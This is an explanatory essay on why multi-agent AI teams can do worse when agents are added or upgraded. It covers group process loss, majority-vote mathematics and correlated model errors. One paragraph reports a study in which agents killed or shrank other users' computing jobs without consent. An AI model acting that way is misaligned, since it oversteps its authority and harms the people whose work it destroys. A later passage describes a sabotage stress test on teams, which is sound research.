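# Why adding more capable agents can make an AI team perform worse

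## AI teams and the case for adding agents

An AI team is two or more language-model agents whose outputs go into one result, or whose actions affect the same task or environment. Developers build such teams to write software, search the web or analyse company accounts. They usually expect a team to improve when they add an agent or replace a weaker model with a stronger one. It often does, but sometimes it gets worse, and this can happen even when the new agent is better than every agent already there.

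A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the task and the record of what has happened so far, chooses an action, such as searching the web or running a program, receives the result, and repeats. Each pass through the loop is called a turn and adds to the record. Once the record outgrows the context window, the agent can no longer see part of it. Messages from other agents also take up space in this window.

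### Five ways to lay out a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorts agent systems into five layouts and compares them in 260 configurations.

| Layout | Who exchanges messages | Where the output comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | The one agent |
| Independent | Each agent reports to an aggregator and never sees the others' work | The aggregator, which joins the reports |
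| Centralised | An orchestrator exchanges messages with each of the other agents | The orchestrator |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other, over rounds of debate | The agents' consensus |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator with each agent, plus some messages between the agents | The orchestrator, after exchanges among the agents |

The orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to the others and assembles their results. It can catch a mistake before it reaches the final output, but everything has to pass through it. In the independent layout that Kim and colleagues tested, the aggregator is deliberately simple. It joins the agents' reports without comparing them or counting votes, so any gain must come from parallel work alone. Other builders use a majority vote instead. The procedure that turns the members' outputs into one team output is called the team's combining rule, and the team's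 performance depends heavily on it.

The layouts also differ in how much computing they use. If one agent can take up to 10 turns, four independent agents can take up to 40 in total, and four agents that debate for three rounds can take up to 120.

### Why more agents looked like a good bet

The simplest team consists of one model that answers the same question many times, with a vote at the end. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, tried this with up to 40 answers per question. Their procedure scores each answer by its similarity to all the others and keeps the one with the highest total, which for a maths or multiple-choice question simply means the most frequent answer. Llama2-13B, a small model from Meta, rose from 35% to 59% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. That put it ahead of Llama2-70B, a model of the same family with about five times as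 many parameters, which scored 54% from a single try. All three models that voted improved on all five tests, though for Llama2-70B the gain at tracking the state of a chess game was a single point. (The "agents" in the title are mostly single answers, with no tools and no loop, so the result is better evidence for voting than for teamwork.)

Taking a majority vote over repeated tries can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often a single try is right. If a model answers a question with two possible answers correctly 60% of the time, independently on each try, a majority of three tries is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 15%. *PACE* (2026), a study of what coordination adds to repeated sampling, states the general rule that a vote over independent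 draws beats a single draw on questions where the single draw is right more than half the time, and does worse below that point. When there are many possible wrong answers, voting can help even if the model is right less than half the time, since the right answer only has to be more common than each wrong one. A benchmark mixes questions that voting helps with questions that it hurts, so the average score can rise with more votes while the team gets steadily worse at the hard questions.

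Later tests of voting have had mixed results. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) retested the method with groups of up to 25 and reports that larger groups were better at solving math problems, though a gap in adversarial robustness remained. Voting worked less well with agents that take actions. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes web-browsing agents that sample several candidate actions at each step and carry out the most popular. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, their success rate fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with twenty. According to the paper, the likely cause is that the count split votes between actions that meant the same thing but were worded differently.

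Debate was the other source of optimism. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du and colleagues (2023) had three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over two rounds. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 81.8% on arithmetic and from 77% to 85% on grade-school maths, and rose further with more agents. Similar hopes led to Mixture-of-Agents, a later design in which models synthesise other models' drafts. Du and colleagues noted that debate takes a lot of computation and that the copies sometimes confidently agree on a wrong answer. Debate did much worse on code in tests by Li and colleagues, where debating Llama2 models solved none of the programming exercises in a standard set. Working alone, the smaller model solved 14% and the larger 24%. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to noise from each model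 drawing on the others' answers, which broke up the logic of the code.

### What a group could do and what it does

Psychologists encountered the same puzzle in human groups decades earlier. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, complained that researchers often failed to distinguish what groups accomplish from what they are able to accomplish. Steiner called the second potential productivity, the output a group would achieve if it combined its members' abilities perfectly. Process loss is the difference between potential and actual productivity. In an invented example from Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), *Group Performance and Leadership*, one person pulls 100 kg and a group of four pulls 105 kg. The group pulls more than the individual but loses nearly three quarters of its 400 kg potential.

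What counts as the potential depends on the task. Steiner distinguished several types, and Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, match them to AI teams:

- **Disjunctive:** one good answer is enough, provided the team picks it. Maths problems and multiple-choice questions are examples. The potential is that of the best answer anyone offers. If each agent has an independent 50% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one does is 75% for two agents and 87.5% for three, and a twenty-first agent adds less than one in a million.
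- **Additive:** contributions add up, as in a list of ideas with the duplicates struck out. The potential grows with each member who brings something new.
- **Conjunctive:** every part has to succeed, as in a strict sequence of steps where one failure ruins the result. With five agents who each succeed 90% of the time, independently, the chain holds 59% of the time. With ten it holds 35% of the time.
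- **Compensatory:** the team averages its members' estimates, and errors in opposite directions cancel. Forecasting is a modern case. The old one is Francis Galton's of 1907, in which the median guess at the weight of an ox came within 0.8% of the truth. Averaging does nothing about an error that everyone shares.

Fortuna and Bertalanič apply these types to how a team combines contributions, not to the problem, so the same benchmark can be disjunctive for one team and conjunctive for another.

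In the disjunctive case, the team must still pick the right answer, and the rank of the member who found it can affect whether the team does. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 experiment on three-person US Air Force crews. Crews failed to adopt the solution in about one case in ten when the pilot had found it before the discussion, and in one case in three when the lower-ranking gunner had.

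In conjunctive tasks, a group's potential performance itself falls as the group grows. A larger roped party of climbers, for example, is more likely to include a very slow one. Good coordination helps only if the work can be split so that the stronger members take the hard passages and assist the rest.

### Ropes and late software

The best-known measurements of process loss come from Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer (Kravitz and Martin, 1986, *Ringelmann rediscovered*). *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports his finding that one person pulling a rope averaged 63 kg, three people 160 kg and eight people 248 kg. Pairs reached 93% of the sum of their separate efforts, trios 85% and groups of eight 49%. This decline in output per member is called the Ringelmann effect.

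Steiner traced the lost pull to the links between people, since each pair has to pull at the same moment and in the same direction. The measurements fit this explanation surprisingly well. A pair lost 0.14 of one person's pull, a trio 0.45 and a group of eight 4.08. A pair has one link, a trio has three and a group of eight has 28, so each link loses about 0.15 of a person's pull. If the loss per link stayed at the rate for groups of eight, total pull would peak at seven people, and twelve people would pull only about as hard as 2.4 people pulling without any loss.

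Real groups lost less than the extrapolation implied. Ingham, Levinger and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Ringelmann Effect* (1974) and found 91% for pairs, 82% for trios and 78% for groups of six, so the decline levelled off. They then had blindfolded students pull alone while believing that others were pulling behind them. These students still dropped to about 85% of their solo effort, which suggests that most of the loss came from slackening rather than poor timing. It isn't obvious that slackening has any counterpart in a language model. Total output also rose with group size in both studies, so they show diminishing returns rather than harm from adding people.

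The standard reference for the harm that adding workers can do is a book on software, Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). It drew on his experience managing IBM's OS/360 project to state Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." New programmers have to learn the project from people who would otherwise be working on it. If every part of the work also has to be coordinated with every other part, the coordination effort for n workers grows as n(n−1)/2, so three workers need three times as much coordination as two, and four need six times as much. The benefit of splitting the work grows only in proportion to n. Brooks called the law an "outrageous oversimplification", and it depends on the project being late and hard to divide.

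The designers of an AI team can choose its layout, which determines how many communication links it has. Ten agents that all talk to one another have 45 links, while ten that talk only to an orchestrator have ten, but the orchestrator must then fit ten reports into one context window.

### The argument and its premises

With these ideas in hand, the case for adding a capable agent to a team can take the form of six premises:

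1. The newcomer's errors differ from those of the agents already there, so that it sometimes succeeds where they all fail.
2. The team can recognise the best contribution and use it.
3. The work divides among the agents at a cost below the gain.
4. The agents' actions do not undo one another.
5. Each agent keeps to duties and authority that the whole team knows.
6. All the agents pursue the same goal.

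If all six premises hold, the team should do better with the newcomer than without. Not every team needs all six. A vote on a maths question depends almost entirely on premises 1 and 2, because the voters can't delete each other's files, while agents who edit the same program for several days need all six. The newcomer's capability doesn't guarantee any of them. An agent can outscore every other agent on the market and still make the same mistakes as its teammates, or overwrite their work.

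A shorter argument does without most of this. Call V(T) the best score that a team T could reach under the best possible plan for using its members. When a new agent a joins, every plan that was open to the old team is still open, because the team can follow the old plan and leave the newcomer idle. So

V(T + a) ≥ V(T).

The inequality holds even if the new agent is weak or malicious, as long as an idle agent does nothing. It is the strongest reason to think that adding agents cannot hurt, and it is correct for ideal teams. Steiner's climbers are no exception, because their potential falls only when the rules require every new member to reach the top. If the party could leave the newcomer in the valley, it would lose nothing.

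If a team gets worse after adding an agent, something must have stopped it from ignoring the newcomer without any loss. The rule for combining answers may have been imperfect. An equal-weight majority vote, for example, gives the new agent's vote the same weight as the others, however unreliable it is. The newcomer may also have used up resources, even if only the tokens the other agents needed to read its messages before ignoring them. Or the agents may have shared an environment, where a file changed by the newcomer is changed for every agent, including those that ignored it.

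The argument does not apply when a stronger agent replaces a weaker one, because the team can no longer use a plan that relied on the old member. Suppose one agent solves the first six of ten problems and its partner solves only the seventh and eighth, so together they solve eight. Replacing the partner with an agent that solves the first seven brings in a far better agent, but the pair now solves only seven. This loss occurs even with a perfect combining rule and no overhead.

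A team that adds an agent can guarantee that it does no worse than before by always ignoring the newcomer, but then it gains nothing. To improve, it has to follow the newcomer on problems where only the newcomer is right and disregard it where it is wrong, and it has to tell these cases apart without seeing the correct answers.

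## What it means for a team to do worse

An agent counts as more capable than another if it scores higher on the same tasks when working alone. These scores don't measure how well it works with others. Which agent is more capable also depends on the tasks, since an agent that is better at maths may be worse at searching the web.

### Adding, replacing and copying

Developers try to strengthen a team in three ways that are easy to confuse. They can add an agent, which makes the team larger and may bring in new abilities. They can replace a member with a more capable one, which keeps the team the same size but removes whatever the old member contributed. Or they can add another copy of a model already on the team. A copy brings no new knowledge, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second copy may solve a problem the first missed. The voting gains that Li and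 colleagues measured came entirely from adding copies, so they are weak evidence about adding a different model.

A single experiment can combine these changes. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave one agent expert information about a ranking task and found that the team fell further behind this expert as it grew from two agents to eight. The added agents were all non-experts, so average ability fell as the team grew. In a second test, which helps separate the two changes, all four members of a team had the expert information, and the team did about as well as one expert working alone. On these tasks, discussion among four agents did little harm in itself, and the loss came from mixing experts with non-experts.

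### A vote on ten questions

Suppose that three agents each answer ten questions, and the team gives the majority answer. To keep the counting simple, suppose also that agents who get a question wrong all give the same wrong answer.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 7 |
| Agent B | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 6 |
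| Agent C | ✓ | | | | | | | ✓ | | | 2 |
| Majority | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | 6 |

B and C outvote A on questions 2, 3 and 8. A was right on 2 and 3 but wrong on 8, so the vote loses two correct answers and gains one compared with A's answers alone. Whether its score of 6 is good depends on what it is compared with.

| Compare the team with | To find out | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
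| The same team before the change | Whether the change helped | 6.5 before C joined |
| The average member | Whether the team beats an agent picked at random | 5 |
| The best member | Whether the team beats its strongest agent | 7 |
| The at-least-one-correct ceiling | How many right answers the team had but didn't use | 9 |
| One agent with the team's whole budget | Whether the computing would do more good in one agent | Unknown |

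A and B average 6.5 correct answers if they toss a coin whenever they disagree, because they agree on the right answer to four questions and disagree on five (4 + 2.5). Adding C lowers the team's score by half a question, to 6. If B and C had been the original pair, they would have averaged 4, and adding A would have raised the score to 6. Whether the same three-agent team counts as a decline or an improvement therefore depends on which pair came first. In the second case, the developers would be right to add A, but they would do better still to use A alone.

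The example also shows how replacing an agent with a more capable one can make the team worse. If C, which scores 2 alone, is replaced by an agent D that is right on questions 4 to 7 and question 10, the average member's score rises from 5 to 6 and the ceiling from 9 to 10, but the majority vote's score falls from 6 to 4. C's two right answers were on questions where only one other agent was right, so each decided the vote. D scores 5 alone, but A and B are both already right on questions 4 to 7, and they outvote D on question 10.

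Copying an agent gives its answers more votes. If the team of A, B and C gains two exact copies of A, the three As win every vote and the team scores 7, the same as A alone. Adding two exact copies of C instead would lower the team's score to 2.

The best member is the agent with the highest score across all the questions, whereas the ceiling is the score the team would get if a perfect judge could pick a different agent for each question. Choosing the best member after seeing the results also favors agents that got lucky. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, avoided this in an experiment with people by choosing the best member based on an earlier round of tasks.

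The budget comparison matters because three agents use roughly three times as much computing as one. A fair comparison might be between the team and A with three tries at each question. We can't tell from the table how well A would do, because that depends on how much its answers vary from one try to the next. Psychologists make a similar comparison using a nominal group, which is a set of people who work separately and never interact. Almaatouq and colleagues compared groups of three with nominal groups of three, so that both had the same hours of labour. *The environment matters*, a comparison of individuals and pairs, lists one more standard, a statistically pooled answer such as the average of separate guesses. If a group discusses a question and does no better than the pooled answer, it has gained nothing from the discussion.

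### Synergy and the relative gap

A team shows weak synergy if it scores above the average of its members, and strong synergy if it matches or beats its best member. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014) uses a stricter test, in which a group must beat its best member, not just match it. The team with three copies of A passes the looser test but fails the stricter one. Failing seems the better verdict, since the team uses five agents to match what one could do alone.

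The relative gap measures how far a team falls short of a chosen reference:

relative gap = (reference − team) / reference

In the original example, the gap to the best member is (7 − 6)/7, or 14%, so the team falls short of strong synergy. The gap to the average member is (5 − 6)/5, or −20%. This gap is negative because the team does better than its average member, so the team shows weak synergy. The gap to the ceiling is (9 − 6)/9, or 33%.

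The size of a team's loss depends on what the team is compared with. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, one of Pappu and colleagues' teams answered 28% correctly. In relative terms, that was 3% below its best member, which scored 29%, and 41.1% below the ceiling of 47.5%. The paper's headline figure is the loss relative to the ceiling.

The ceiling can also be misleadingly high because it counts lucky guesses. If eight agents guess at random on four-option questions, at least one is right 90% of the time. A perfect judge could reach that score only by already knowing the answers.

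A team can exceed the ceiling only if its discussion leads to an answer that no member had alone. Psychologists call a gain beyond anything the members' separate efforts could produce an "assembly bonus". In the example, a team that scored 8 would beat its best member without an assembly bonus, because the members had 9 right answers between them. Psychologists have argued about how often the bonus occurs. Michaelsen, Watson and Black reported one in 1989 in experienced groups working for real rewards. *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?* (Tindale and Larson, 1992) used computer simulations to argue that the result was probably not an assembly bonus. Michaelsen's side replied that the simulations were wrong, and neither side changed its position.

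The size of the gap also depends on whether one counts successes or errors. When a lower number is better, Pappu and colleagues reverse the subtraction and divide the team's extra error by the reference's error. In the example, the team makes four errors and A makes three, so the gap is 14% in accuracy and 33% in errors. The two figures differ more when accuracy is close to 100%. A team that scores 98% against an agent's 99% is about 1% behind in accuracy but makes twice as many errors.

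### When accuracy is not the only outcome

A team can be as accurate as a single agent and still do worse because it is slower. Suppose both get 80% of their tasks right, but the team takes twelve minutes per task and the agent takes eight. Almaatouq and colleagues also measure efficiency, which is score divided by time, and on that measure the team is 33% behind. A group can also do worse on score but better on efficiency. In their study, human groups assigned students to rooms under various constraints, and their solutions scored lower than those of the best scorer in a nominal group. On the most complex versions of the task, however, the groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one.

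*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) points to some likely causes of delay in AI teams, including communication overhead and stragglers, the slow agents that hold up the others. Time and computation should be measured separately, because four agents working in parallel can finish sooner than one and still use more tokens. A slower team with equal accuracy has done worse if somebody is waiting for the answer or if it used more computation.

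**A team that is better on average and worse for one user.** In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated groups of four to sixteen researchers, each with their own agent. The agents shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all the jobs. Agents built on the GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. The researchers whose jobs were killed or shrunk were worse off, but the group usually scored higher in these runs than in runs of the same scenario where this didn't happen, perhaps because the lost jobs were less valuable than the ones that replaced them.

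An average hides such losses. If four users each get 50% of what they asked for, and a change to the team gives three of them 90% and the fourth 10%, the average rises from 50% to 70%. Paliskara and colleagues therefore also report the Jain index, which measures how evenly the users fare. The index is the square of the sum of the users' results, divided by the product of the number of users and the sum of the squared results. It equals 1 when all users do equally well and, with four users, 0.25 when only one of them gets anything. In the hypothetical case above, it falls from 1 to 0.80. But the index measures only evenness, so it would also be 1 if all four users got only 10%. When agents serve different people, the lowest individual result should be reported with the average. Whether the team did worse overall depends on how much one user's loss should count against the others' gains.

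Pappu and colleagues gave one team member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the group, but the teams' results hardly suffered. They hypothesize that discussion pulls the answer towards the middle, which weakens a saboteur's influence just as it weakens an expert's. The same tendency could therefore make a team less accurate and more resistant to sabotage. However, they ran the sabotage test on teams without an expert, so no single team showed both effects.

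Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common sabotage is. Suppose a single agent normally scores 90 and a team 85, but sabotage reduces the agent's score to 0 and the team's to 80. If sabotage affects 1% of tasks, the agent averages 89.1 and the team just under 85. If it affects 10%, the agent averages 81 and the team 84.5. They break even at about 6%. This assumes that both face the same risk, although a team has more members to corrupt. A benchmark without sabotage would show the team's five-point disadvantage but not its greater resilience.

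### Human groups that know their expert

Human groups usually do better than their average member but rarely better than their best. Pappu and colleagues, summarizing earlier psychological research, add that groups reliably match their expert once they know who the expert is. That research concerns tasks with a demonstrable answer, where a member who is right can show the others why.

Telling a group to look for its best member helps less than telling it who that is. Meslec and colleagues had 48 groups of students rank twelve items by their usefulness after a plane crash in northern Canada. Groups told to identify their most capable member and improve on that person's ranking still fell about 6 points short of their best member on average. Groups told to agree on every item fell about 8 points short, a difference that chance could easily explain. In a second study, on survival on the moon,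 some groups first read about ants that follow the most successful forager and then devised their own rule for deciding. These groups beat their best member by 3 points on average, while groups given no guidance fell 2.5 points short. But only 19 groups read about the ants, and their results varied so much that the true average advantage over the best member could be zero.

A team that knows who its expert is may still give that person's judgement too little weight. Mahmoodi and colleagues tested pairs in Denmark, Iran and China on a visual task and found that partners gave each other's judgements nearly equal weight even when they differed in skill. This persisted despite feedback about the difference and payment for joint accuracy. Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) gives Dr Bahrami's example of a household where everyone has an equal say over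 utility suppliers, although one member understands money far better.

*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* reports that in visual tasks of this kind, pairs with similar eyesight make better joint decisions than either partner alone, but very unequal pairs don't. Its favoured explanation is that people share their confidence, which combines what they saw with how reliable their eyesight is, and their partners can't separate the two. If a pair adds up its members' confidence and follows the total, partners with sensitivities s₁ and s₂ have a joint sensitivity of (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Equal partners are then 41% more sensitive together than alone, but a pair does worse than its better member if the weaker partner has less than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity.

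The results may differ from those of the survival studies partly because an expert on survival can explain why matches are useless on the moon, while nobody can prove what they glimpsed on a screen. How partners communicate also matters. According to *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, unequal pairs were at a disadvantage even when the weaker partner was always the same person, but not when they reported their confidence through a non-verbal system supplied by the experimenters. Pairs of similar ability, however, gained less from that system than from talking freely.

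## Redundancy: agents that make the same mistakes

The reason to add an agent is that it should make different mistakes from the agents already on the team. An agent that fails on the same questions as its teammates is redundant, however capable it is. Often a redundant agent only wastes computing, but under some rules for combining the agents' answers, it also makes the team less accurate.

### What independent errors are worth

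The gains from voting on two-option questions follow from the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that all voters are equally accurate, that each is right more than half the time, and that their errors are independent, meaning a voter is no more or less likely to be wrong when another voter is wrong. Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

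Suppose a team of three independent agents decides by majority vote, and each agent is right 70% of the time. All three are right on 34.3% of questions and exactly two on 44.1%, so the team is right on 78.4%. If developers replace all three with agents that are right 75% of the time and also independent, the team's accuracy rises to 84.4%. But if the new agents always give the same answer, voting adds nothing and the team is right 75% of the time, which is 3.4 percentage points worse than before even though each agent is five points better.

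Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose the new agents all answer alike with probability c and answer independently otherwise. The team's accuracy is then

0.75c + 0.844(1 − c),

which drops below the old team's 78.4% once c exceeds about 0.64.

Adding capable agents can do similar damage. Suppose the developers keep the three original agents and add copies of a single 75% agent, all of which always give the same answer. The table compares the best possible rule for combining the agents' answers with an equal-weight vote that breaks ties by coin toss.

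| Copies added | Accuracy with equal votes | Accuracy with the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.6% |
| 2 | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 81.6% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 81.6% |

The first two copies help because they give extra weight to a better agent, but the third cancels the gain. With four, the copies hold four of the seven votes, so the original agents no longer affect the result. The best rule treats all the copies as one voter and gives its answer slightly more weight than each of the others'. Under this rule, the first copy helps and the rest have no effect.

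So when a team adds redundant agents, its accuracy levels off under the best rule for combining their answers. It falls only under a rule that doesn't adjust for the redundancy, such as giving every agent an equal vote. No rule could raise the upgraded team's accuracy above 75%, because its three agents are each right 75% of the time and always agree.

### Effective team size

A simple formula expresses how much a correlated team is worth. Suppose N agents each estimate a number, their errors have the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The variance of their average error adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances and divides by N², which gives

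(σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r).

A team of M independent agents would have a variance of σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective team size:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

As N grows, M approaches but never exceeds 1/r. With a correlation of 0.2, ten agents are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above five. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two. Using a similar measure, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine model judges provides only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes.

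The formula describes how much averaging steadies an estimate. It doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be, and pairwise correlations in general can't. Consider two teams of three agents that answer four questions, where each agent gets two right:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Majority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team: who is right | A, B, C | A | B | C | 1 |
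| Second team: who is right | Nobody | B, C | A, C | A, B | 3 |

Every pair of agents in both teams has an error correlation of exactly zero, yet one team's vote gets one question right and the other's gets three. The team with the worse vote has the higher ceiling, because at least one of its agents is right on four questions, compared with three for the other team. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations among three or more models don't determine how often all of them fail together, and so don't determine the ceiling.

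### A floor under the error rate

With a further assumption about how errors arise, it is possible to work out how well a very large team could do. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that each agent has a hidden score on each true-or-false question and errs when the score falls below a threshold. The score is

√ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ.

Here U is a random quantity that all the agents share, which might stand for how easy the question is, ξ is the agent's own luck, and ρ is the correlation between two agents' scores. In a very large team the individual luck averages out. The majority is then wrong whenever U is so low that each agent is more likely to be wrong than right, which happens with probability

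Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ),

where e is the error rate of a single agent and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each agent is right 75% of the time and ρ is 0.55, the average that Turkmen and colleagues estimated for twelve models on medical questions, the floor is about 18%. Infinitely many agents would still get nearly one question in five wrong. No combining rule can do better, and under these assumptions a plain majority does equally well in the limit, so adding more of the same agents produces a plateau even with equal votes.

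Predictions of this floor can be wrong for two reasons. First, the correlation ρ between models' hidden scores is usually higher than the correlation r between their results marked right or wrong, and confusing the two gives badly wrong predictions. For 67 models on a set of competition maths problems, Chen measured a ρ of 0.78 and an r of 0.53. Second, even with the right figure, this kind of statistical model predicted that all 67 would fail together on 2.1% of problems, but they did so on 5.2%. Because that 5.2% was only 17 problems, the size of the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that every model fails a few problems for reasons that pairwise correlations don't capture.

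The best rule for combining votes also has to be learned. Turkmen and colleagues estimated it from 8,000 examples by recording which answer was usually right for each pattern of votes. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns of true and false, so many patterns were rare or missing. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the team's error was 14.1% with six well-chosen models and 17.1% with all thirteen, while the best model alone had an error of about 15%. In theory the extra models could do no harm, but they made the rule harder to learn.

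### Thirty copies of one model

Copies of the same model that answer separately are independent on any given question, in that one copy's answer doesn't affect another's. Their errors still correlate across a whole test, because some questions are harder for that model than others. Suppose each copy has a 95% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 45% chance on the rest, for an average of 70%. A majority vote of three copies is then right only 70.9% of the time, compared with 78.4% if every question were equally hard. Accuracy falls to 70.3% with five copies and 69.6% with seven, because extra votes make the majority more likely to be wrong on the harder half.

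Fortuna and Bertalanič measured this with 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in teams of up to 30 copies. They gave the teams questions where one right answer is enough and estimation problems where the team averages its members' guesses.

On questions with one right answer, the ceiling on a team's accuracy is the share of questions that at least one copy answers correctly. Averaged over the models, this share rose from 34.3% with one copy to 54.4% with thirty on grade-school maths, and from 52.4% to 67.7% on a hard subset of MMLU. But going from two copies to thirty raised the accuracy of the team's vote by only 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the test. The copies' answers had an average correlation of 0.78, which gives a team of thirty an effective size of about 1.3 independent copies.

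This is because a vote among copies picks whatever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. From samples of each model's answers, Fortuna and Bertalanič could predict the vote's accuracy to within half a point on average. Making word choice more random didn't help either in the one model they tested. The ceiling rose, but the additional answers were scattered over different mistakes, and the vote's accuracy stayed the same.

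The copies did improve when they could read one another's answers and revise. On grade-school maths, teams of five went from 34.1% to 61.9% after two rounds of revision. But a copy with one teammate gained 26.5 points and a copy with 29 teammates gained 26.6, so team size made almost no difference. Much of the gain probably came from a second chance to think. After revision, increasing the team from five copies to thirty significantly lowered accuracy for six of the 13 models and raised it for three. The largest drop was three points. The paper suggests that a wrong intermediate result shared by several copies can pull the others towards it.

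These findings may not carry over to stronger agents. The models had between 3 and 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the prompts told them to state the answer before explaining it. Two models worked through the problem first anyway. Their answers were less correlated (0.66, compared with 0.81 for the other models), and voting among thirty copies scored 7.2 and 2.8 points higher than a single copy. Voting changed the other models' scores by no more than a point. Reasoning first seems to make the copies' mistakes more varied, which lets voting remove more of them.

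### Shared bias in estimates

Averaging did little for the estimation problems. These were Fermi problems, which ask for a rough figure such as the number of piano tuners in a city, and the errors were measured in powers of ten. For copies of one model, the squared error of the average splits into two parts:

bias² + spread²/N.

Bias is how far the model's typical estimate for that problem is from the truth, and spread is how much its estimates vary from one try to the next. A larger team reduces only the error from spread. Bias made up about 87% of the squared error, so even infinitely many copies could remove only about 13%. Averaging reduced the absolute error by about 6%.

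Using different models should help if their biases point in different directions. A team of five mid-sized models from different developers had an error 25.8% lower than its average member's and also beat its best member. But the models' biases were still substantially correlated, averaging 0.63 between pairs.

Some of this overlap came from a faulty answer key. The reference answers to some problems were implausible, including one for the number of a person's ancestors. On 144 of the 529 problems, the models' median estimate differed from the reference answer by more than a factor of 1,000. When Fortuna and Bertalanič excluded these problems, the correlation between models fell to 0.41, though bias still made up 82% of the squared error. Excluding them may also have removed some genuine shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found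 that answer-key errors had a smaller effect in 15 models. Its most robust estimates put the correlation between models at 0.64 to 0.67, and an audit flagged only 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong. Removing those changed the models' average error per problem by about 5%, too little for a faulty key to be the main explanation for the correlation.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

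A test of Colombian law shows how much shared mistakes can hurt a team of different models, including several strong ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions (all but five).

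The 15 models averaged about 75%, so the team showed weak synergy. But 15 independent agents with that accuracy would reach about 98% by majority vote, even if all the wrong votes went to the same option. The real team missed most of that gain because its members often got the same questions wrong. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Giving weaker models equal votes also contributed, but they can outvote the best model only if enough of them are wrong at once.

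Flaws in the test caused some of the shared failures. A few of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models hadn't received or on a court ruling issued after their training. One had a self-contradictory answer option, "thirty percent (10%)". Lucky guesses probably inflate the ceiling of 98.4%. Chen gave a pool of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. At least one model got each question right when options were provided, but every model got the same 10 questions wrong without them.

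### Do stronger models err more alike?

In the worked example, upgrading the agents made the team perform worse because the agents became more alike as they improved. Two papers from 2025 found this pattern in real models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. The study also covered 349 models tested on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

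The more accurate the two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. In the HELM data, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models one standard deviation above average, the regression gives about 74%. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. In the Hugging Face data, the same increase in accuracy added five points, sharing a company added nearly seven, and sharing an architecture added nearly eight. A third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, also showed more correlated errors among the more accurate models.

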